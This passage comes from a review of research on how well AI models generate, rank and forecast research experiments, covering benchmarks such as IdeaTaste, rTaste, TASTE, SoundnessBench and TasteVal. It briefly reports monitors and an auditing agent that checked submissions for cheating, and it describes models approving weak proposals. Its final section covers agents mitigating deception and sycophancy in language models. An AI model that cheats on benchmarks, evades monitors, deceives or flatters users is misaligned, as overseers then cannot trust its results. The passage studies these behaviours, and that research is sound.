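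The disagreement with SnyderBench is also smaller than it looks. Hall and Myers's graders judged whether a design was convincing, whereas a proposal in IdeaTaste gets credit only for a design that somebody published, even though a different one can be just as good. The models that did well on SnyderBench were also the strongest of 2026, while most of those in IdeaTaste are smaller, cheaper models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

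### Whether resemblance to human choices is a good measure

A proposal gets no credit in IdeaTaste if no 2026 paper resembles it, whether it is a bad idea or a good one that everyone overlooked. What a field publishes also depends on fashion, funding and the available data. Christian Szegedy traced most of his best work to ideas that others called useless, so he might well have scored badly on IdeaTaste.

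The results give some support to this objection, since matching more human ideas was not a sign of quality among the six models. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, had matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals worst, at 22.5 out of 100. They rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash best, at 46.9, though it had some of the lowest matching scores.

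Zhong and colleagues reply that the unmatched proposals are not overlooked opportunities, because reviewers rated them the least likely to succeed.

| Score out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals that match a paper | AI proposals that match none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

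The reply is only partly convincing. Both groups of proposals scored below the papers, but they scored much closer to each other, with almost the same overall rating. The papers also had an advantage on expected success, because they describe projects that had already gone well enough for someone to write them up. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, so the review was hardly blind in practice. Even so, the review is evidence against the idea that the unmatched proposals contain many good ideas that have been overlooked.

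Scientists have a different bias, which favors ideas like their own. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that models had written from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers, giving 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They were more willing to pursue a hypothesis the more it resembled their own, even though they considered such hypotheses less novel. In deciding what to pursue, they gave a hypothesis's likelihood of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, however highly they rated them. The scientists knew that an AI had written every hypothesis and did not rate any human ones, so we can't tell from the survey whether the models' ideas were better or worse than the scientists'.

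Funders may also favor familiar topics. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of US grant applications in which scientists who used AI to help write them proposed topics closer to recently funded projects. At the National Institutes of Health, applications with heavy AI use won funding more often, and the papers that followed were modestly more routine. Scientists who use AI may differ in other ways that explain some of this. But if reviewers reward familiar topics, a model could learn to win their approval while its questions became less valuable.

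Tang and Yang's measure has the opposite problem, because it treats distance from the sources as good in itself. Hamming's requirement of a reasonable attack suggests otherwise, since an idea close to existing work is more likely to come with a way to start. Human researchers also tend to keep an existing question and change the method. In IdeaTaste, the 2026 papers shared problems with one another 3.5 to 7 times as often as they shared approaches.

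Experts can judge ideas directly, without comparing them with past choices, but their judgments are noisy. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 double-blind comparisons between ideas from different AI systems. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The ranking of the systems barely changed when the researchers left out half of the experts, so a large number of unreliable votes can still produce a stable average. That only works if the voters share some standard, and the people who graded questions in SnyderBench did not appear to share one.

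### When experts preferred the models' ideas

AI research ideas have scored higher than human ones for novelty in some blind comparisons. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review both human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the 79 reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, and that the difference in feasibility was not significant.

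The agent wrote about 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and selected from the rest by ranking them in a tournament. The experts wrote their ideas for the study, and few people produce their best idea on request. A model could beat such ideas and still lose to the papers that made a scholar's reputation, which SnyderBench uses for comparison.

Novelty is also only a small part of what makes a question good, and an idea can be new because nobody thought it worth trying. The topics were given in advance, so the result is little evidence of how well AI systems choose what to work on. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports that the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

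Some newer evidence favours models on more than novelty. In the blind review for IdeaTaste, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored 63.5 for contribution, compared with 54.0 for the 2026 papers, and slightly higher on soundness. They scored lower on feasibility and expected success. The review covered only 16 proposals, all in areas of computing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models cannot tell what is worth studying, especially as DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far from the strongest model available.

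## Judging candidate experiments before running them

A researcher can rarely run every candidate experiment. To choose among them, the researcher has to judge how much each one is worth running and forecast what it would show, before any result exists.

Suppose the researcher who tried mirror images on one classifier is deciding where to try them next. One candidate is handwritten digits. A mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, so the researcher can predict that mirroring won't help, and the experiment is hardly worth running. Another candidate is chest X-rays. Mirroring moves the heart to the wrong side, which might confuse the classifier or give it useful variety. The researcher can't predict which, and the result would be useful to hospitals.

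### How a forecast saves money

An experiment with a yes-or-no result has an expected information gain of at most 0.19 bits if a researcher is justifiably 97% sure of the result. Suppose a laboratory has 20 candidate experiments that cost $500 each, and a forecaster can tell that eight of the results are practically certain. Skipping those eight saves $4,000 of the $10,000 total and loses almost no information.

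Skipping experiments because a forecaster is sure of their results only works if the forecaster is right when it is sure. A forecaster that is 97% sure of the wrong result would rule out the experiment that would have been most informative.

Near-certain success is a reason to skip an experiment that is meant to test an idea. The opposite is true when the aim is to improve a product. A team that wants a more accurate classifier, for example, should start with the changes most likely to improve it.

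### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts is. For each yes-or-no event, take the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and average them:

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

In this made-up example, three people forecast whether each of five experiments will pass a test, and two of the five do. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

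| Experiment | Passed? | Base-rate forecast | Cautious forecast | Certain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.138 | 0.20 |

The base-rate forecaster uses only the fact that two in five experiments usually pass. The cautious and certain forecasters favor the same outcome for every experiment, and both are wrong about experiment 3. The penalty for that mistake, before averaging, is 1 point for the certain forecaster and only 0.36 for the cautious one, which is enough to put the cautious one ahead.

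Scores are easier to interpret as degrees of confidence. Someone who is always 60% sure, and is right 60% of the time, scores 0.24. If both figures are 74%, the score is 0.19, and if both are 90%, it is 0.09.

### Agents judging their own ideas

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents make both judgements about their own proposed experiments, and then had nearly all of the experiments carried out. Six models each read seven language-processing papers, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, first alone and then as a team in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth settled the final list. Each attempt was supposed to produce five small experiments that would show whether a direction deserved a larger study. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests,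 leaving 415 experiments.

For each experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis, a method and a threshold that a measured number had to pass. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked its five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. For comparison, a fresh copy of the same model made its own forecasts and ranking after seeing only the paper and the registrations.

A separate agent then attempted each experiment, regardless of its rank, with up to 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. Ordinary research seldom shows what the rejected experiments would have found. Three models audited the results, judging whether each experiment had followed its registration and whether its evidence was valid, and rating its research value from 0 to 3. Two models also searched the literature for earlier work.

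The agents were fairly good at producing candidate experiments. After the auditing and the search, 194 of the 415 experiments were judged sound, valuable and new. On average, about three in five experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3.

But many of the experiments were obvious next steps. Kanke asked each of the six models to list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the registered experiments matched something on these lists. For example, one paper presented a method for generating text faster, with an argument in the appendix that the method was correct. All eight attempts by the larger models put a check of that argument first. Only 5% of experiments explored a direction that the paper merely hinted at. Of the 194 good experiments, 73 went beyond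 the paper in a way that a panel of model reviewers considered non-obvious.

The experiment the agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of skill at ranking, because taking the first experiment the agent had written did about as well. The agent's ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 points worse to 15 better. Agents tended to write down their obvious ideas first, and then ranked their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. The experiment ranked first was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

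The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who used only the pass rate on the other papers (lower is better). This is roughly the difference between being 74% sure and 60% sure, which leaves most results too uncertain to skip the experiment. The fresh copies forecast about as well as the agents, so having searched the literature and read the code gave no measurable benefit. This may be partly because each registration had to be detailed enough for a separate agent to carry out, so the proposer knew little that it didn't contain. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

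Passing the threshold was also a poor guide to whether an experiment was informative. In four attempts on one paper, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

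The models differed in how strict they made their tests. Experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two OpenAI models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. A high pass rate may just mean that a model set itself easy tests.

The study's main weakness is that all its labels came from models. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested, and the auditors rated the experiments' value after seeing the results. They ranked passing experiments higher, mostly because the evidence was clearer. The agents' first choices were also more likely to pass than their last choices (47% against 29%). Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore come from a shared tendency to favor clear positive results.

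There is some evidence that the auditors could recognise bad work. Kanke had another model plant a defect in copies of ten finished experiments, and the auditors caught eight of the ten and flagged none of the originals. But spotting invalid experiments doesn't show that they could tell which experiments were valuable. Without human ratings, we also can't say whether a scientist would have chosen better.

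Every experiment was going to run however the agent ranked them, and an agent might reason more carefully if its ranking decided which ones ran. The agent also couldn't revise its choices after seeing a first result, whereas the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested could.

Ranking experiments before running them matters more when they are expensive or slow. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 when a model worked alone and about $24 when it worked as a team. When experiments cost about $3 to $5 each, a researcher can run all five and ignore the ranking, but that isn't an option when each one takes a month.

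### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with humans as judges of research proposals. It used proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, because progress on many of the field's questions has no clear measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

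For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so the order of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

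The 77% figure describes cases selected for being clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's preference is a poor guide to another's. Researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above chance, and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only when the first researcher was also strongly confident, and it rose further when the scores were at least two points apart.

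The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models had nobody to discuss it with. The models did worse than people who had talked the proposals over, on pairs where those people had a firm view, but this doesn't show that a model does worse than a single expert on a typical proposal.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although judges were instructed not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs, much worse than guessing.

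A consistent mistake like this is easier to correct than a random one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. More thinking also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but no other model improved consistently.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right.

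### The bias towards approval

Judges that don't rank experiments can still be useful if they can reject ones that could not work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each proposal included the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. Twelve models had to classify each proposal as sound or weak. The reference labels were based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the papers.

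With an ordinary instruction, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for weak proposals and 36.2% for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

It's useful to work out what these rates would do to the whole set, in which 42% of proposals are weak.

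| Filter | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Weak share of what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Ordinary instruction | 74.0% | 91.8% | 37% |
| Strict instruction | 19.9% | 36.2% | 28% |

Filtering with the ordinary instruction barely changes which experiments a laboratory would run, and filtering with the strict one loses almost two-thirds of the sound proposals. The strict instruction mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds, without making them better at telling weak from sound. For the twelve models, the average of their success rates on weak and on sound proposals was about 59% with the ordinary instruction and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instruction, rejecting 72% of weak proposals while still approving 66% of sound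 ones.

The labels are a little unfair to the models, because the conference's reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked some down for flaws in the results, which a proposal can't reveal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. Bao and colleagues found that models were similarly lenient towards scientific hypotheses. None of the twelve models is among the newest, though, and the stronger ones scored better.

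### What happened when researchers ran the ideas

Experts are the standard in these tests, but their advance judgements are not reliable either. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that expert reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. In their follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

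| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed except for the overall rating. The difference between these changes is statistically significant. Human ideas scored higher afterwards, but their lead is not significant when each project is counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they turned out worse.

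Scores before execution were mostly weakly related to scores after it. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting in advance even tended to be less exciting in the end. Reviewers of the finished projects considered a wider range of factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a newer model's ideas might hold up better. But the results also give reason to doubt the reviewers, whose difficulty in judging an unexecuted idea has nothing to do with the model's age.

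Advance ratings of ideas are therefore an unreliable standard for training or testing a model's judgement. Experimental outcomes are more reliable, at least in fields where experiments produce a numerical result.

### Learning from old results

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments, which took about 172,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Each record describes a starting system, a change to it and how much the change helped. The changes ranged from a different learning rate, which controls how fast a network adjusts during training, to a new network design. The model being tested, usually Claude Opus 5, predicted the gain from each change before seeing the result.

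Wang and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Across five research set-ups, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 using only general knowledge and 0.77 after reading records of other experiments on the same set-up. Records from different set-ups helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five systems that all learn to predict text.

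The better predictions led to better choices. When the model had to pick 3 experiments out of 16, it lost 58% less gain on average from missing the best candidate if it had records from the same set-up. In a longer search, where an agent could choose 24 experiments over several rounds, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with records from the same set-up than without any records.

Missing information seems to have limited the predictions more than weak reasoning did. On one set-up, predictions from 13 language models had correlations between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them. Raising a model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

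However, a laboratory has to produce the records first. Each took about 65 GPU-hours on average, and in the set-up with the best predictions, the model had read 320 records before predicting 160 new results. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments anyway gets the records as a by-product, but a group starting on a new problem doesn't have them.

Records of past experiments can also mislead when the starting points differ. One proposed change involved Muon, a recent algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looks up similar experiments predicted an improvement. But the target system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, probably because it could use the description of the system.

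### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Researchers can also forecast an experiment's result after it has started but before most of the money is spent. Those who train models often watch the beginning of a run and stop it if it looks unpromising. If a laboratory starts eight runs, takes each to 20% of its length and finishes only the best-looking one, it pays for the equivalent of 2.4 full runs instead of 8. This is worthwhile only if early results predict which run will end up best.

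Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well language models can do this, using 682 real training runs. Each model saw the first fifth of a run's progress curve, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and had to predict the rest. The scoring compares a forecast's error with the error from assuming that the curve will stay where it is:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value).

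A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect. On smooth curves that track a network's errors during training, the best language model scored 0.66, only slightly more than the best program that only extends the curve, which scored 0.62. The language models led by much more on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, scoring 0.43 against 0.13. About a third of that lead came from reading the description and the code.

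When Zhao and colleagues included related runs in the prompt, errors on the smooth curves fell by 39%. A small model they trained on public logs matched the best general-purpose model on those curves. On sparsely recorded runs that hobbyists and small groups had posted online, every method lost most of its skill.

In one pilot test, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the observed part of training, so the early curves didn't help tell them apart. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking whichever run was ahead was right for 46% of pairs. In another pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts decided which run to continue in each group. The chosen runs came very close to the best possible result and used 33.5% to 42.6% less training than the rule of keeping the current leaders.

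No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail, even though stopping those early would save the most. A run can look healthy for its first fifth and collapse later for reasons that the early log doesn't show.

### What better forecasts would fix

Better forecasts would save the most in searches with many candidates that are expensive to test and scored on a single number, such as tuning how a large model is trained. They would also help an agent skip checks whose results it can already predict, provided it could tell when its confidence was justified.

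Accurate forecasts would not add new candidates. If a model proposes only obvious extensions of a paper, the forecasts will pick out the best of those. Using forecasts carelessly could even make the choices worse. In Kanke's study, the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way passed their thresholds less often than the others, so choosing whatever is most likely to pass would favour safe experiments over original ones.

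Forecasting a result also doesn't check whether the experiment is well designed. The agent that set its threshold at 8 points instead of 5 could have correctly predicted that it would fall short, without learning that the higher threshold made a result supporting the hypothesis count as a failure.

Many important proposals have no number to forecast. The researchers who rated safety proposals for Baig and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether a technique would work, which an experiment could settle. But someone choosing between a study of how models deceive people and a study of how to monitor models has to compare the value of two answers, and would have to do so even if they knew both answers in advance.

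## Designing the next experiment on a fixed, scored problem

The agents in Kanke's study ranked their experiments once, before seeing any results. Researchers more often run one experiment and use the result to choose the next. When the problem is fixed and each attempt is scored, the best AI models now make these choices more efficiently than human experts. The strongest evidence comes from *TasteVal*, which compared 20 models with 24 experts on the same problems.

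### One agent proposes, another carries out

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to measure the choice of experiments separately from their execution. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads reports on them, but can't run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment. The human experts also used this Coder, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

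The eight tasks are secret so that solutions can't spread online, but the paper includes an example that the benchmark doesn't use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting good-quality text, and every language counts equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. One round goes like this:

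1. The Researcher describes an experiment. In the example, it wants a reference point, so it gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. It repeats the Zulu and Basque text until those shares are full.
2. A monitoring model reads the description and sends it back if it would leave research decisions to the Coder.
3. The Coder writes the code, trains the model and scores it twice. The Researcher sees the score on a validation set. A score on a hidden test set decides the final result.
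4. Another monitor checks that the Coder's report contains no test scores and no advice about what to try next.
5. The Researcher reads the report, which gives the error for each language, and chooses the next experiment.

The Researcher might now test whether repeating the Zulu text nearly five times helps, or whether removing spam and cookie notices from all nine languages matters more. It can't test everything, because its experiments may use only 40 hours on a single high-end GPU. The time it spends thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, but each attempt must end within 120 hours.

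### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by the computing time that good choices save. The compute multiplier is the computing time an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. Because two runs rarely end on the same score, they compare the runs at the worse run's final score. The worse run counts as having used its whole budget, and the better run counts only the hours it took to reach that score.

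In the paper's example, an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The second row of this table adds a made-up model that does worse than the expert.

| | Model's final score | Score at which they are compared | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's example | 1.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
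| Weaker model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

On this scale, 0 is a deliberately weak submission and 1 is the expert's final result.

A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so being twice as fast on one task cancels out being half as fast on another. If one model had produced both rows of the table, its ordinary average would be 1.125, slightly better than the expert. Its geometric mean would be 0.71, which is fairer to an expert who was four times as fast on one task and half as fast on the other.

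A multiplier of 2 means that a researcher gets the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half as many GPUs would be enough, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra GPUs only allow more experiments in each round.

The comparison is uninformative when a model is much weaker or much stronger than the experts. It can't distinguish between models that finish below an expert's first submission, and if a model overtakes the expert early, it doesn't measure what the model does afterwards. To avoid this, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the closest of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5) and then converted the results. The newest models' multipliers therefore depend on an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts. Such conversion rates vary up to ninefold between tasks.

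### The best models overtake the experts

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
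| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half as much computing time as the experts, and it is the only model whose interval is entirely above 1 in the standard set-up. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly for salary. An auditing agent found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the four leading models, so cheating doesn't seem to explain the lead.

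The expert baseline is a demanding standard. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The baseline is the best attempt by any expert on each task, whereas a model's result averages six attempts, so a typical expert would probably score below 1. However, the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many would do at work. They also had to learn to write descriptions for an unfamiliar Coder. The monitor rejected between five and six of their descriptions per run, mostly for leaving out details, although rejected descriptions used no GPU time.

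The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Leaving out the two newest models hardly changes the 3-month estimate. The estimate gets longer with smaller budgets but stays within that interval for budgets as small as 10 hours. The faster trend covers less than a year, and the tasks differ so much that the multiplier of any single model is less certain than the trend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer pair of models in November, too late for the comparison.

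Final scores have not accelerated in this way. They have doubled relative to the expert's score about every 14.6 months over the whole period. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose only 1.6-fold.

The compute multiplier and the final score probably diverge because progress slows during a run, as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert takes 20 hours to reach 0.9 and another 20 to reach 1. A model that reaches each score in half the time will get to 1 after 20 hours, but may only get to 1.1 in the remaining 20. Its compute multiplier is 2 even though its final score is just 10% better. The compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory that wants results of a familiar quality sooner, while the final score matters more to one that wants better results than experts can achieve.

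### How the models and the experts worked

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, half as many as the best experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts typically changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. Newer models kept finding improvements for longer than older ones. After 30 GPU hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings.

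The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied when nothing changed. Later they ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely re-ran an experiment with a different random seed, so it could build on a change that had improved the score only by luck.

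More thinking between experiments seems to help. Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest setting. In another variant, the model had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Under this rule it searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance.

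Separating the Researcher from the Coder could also have held the models back, since a Researcher who can't see the code may miss useful details. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it had scored as the Researcher alone.

### Nobody invented anything

Good experimental taste might involve either new ideas or a skilful choice among old ones. To find out which the models relied on, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' official submissions into four classes:

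- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published parts in a way that nobody has published.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one published part.
- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

The classifier labeled no submission as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including ones that had failed. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from the better runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

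The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none were inventions either. The models' lack of inventions therefore doesn't show that they are missing an ability the experts demonstrated on these tasks. With 40 GPU hours and a visible score, combining methods that already work is probably the sensible strategy. But the results give no evidence about research that needs a new idea, and progress may slow if sustaining the trend requires new ideas.

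### Predicting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read the task, the description of an experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicted the next validation score.

Each error is divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction was off by half a typical step. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because identical experiments give slightly different scores. Re-running 24 experiments nine times each gave an estimate of 0.211 for the minimum error.

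The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. This progress is much slower than the growth in the compute multiplier, so better prediction probably explains only part of the recent gains. The estimate of the minimum leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description, so the models may be closer to the true minimum than they look.

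### When the score is hidden

Jaffe and Sherburn built the tasks to be easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation set closely resembles the test set, so the scores always show a Researcher whether it is making progress. Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress first.

To see how much the visible score helps, they made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation set or scores. The description mentioned a hidden score but not how to calculate it.

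| | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share kept | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19–104% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13–110% |

Both multipliers fell by at least half, but both intervals include 100%, so with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the hidden-score versions. They would probably have done worse on them too, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with experts in the same position.

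In almost every run, the models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing score is a research skill, and Opus 5 seems to be better at it. Still, the models were given the problem, and a correct score existed. Models did worse than human researchers on the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used, where the only score was agreement with experienced researchers.

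All of this evidence comes from machine learning. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives agents similar problems in biology, chemistry and materials science. In one, they may test 384 of 20,000 candidates for an enzyme.

### Automated researchers on known safety problems

Agents have also done well on a practical research problem with a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave them ten kinds of language model misbehavior to mitigate, all of which have public benchmarks. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

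For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its top choice before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test questions.

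The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

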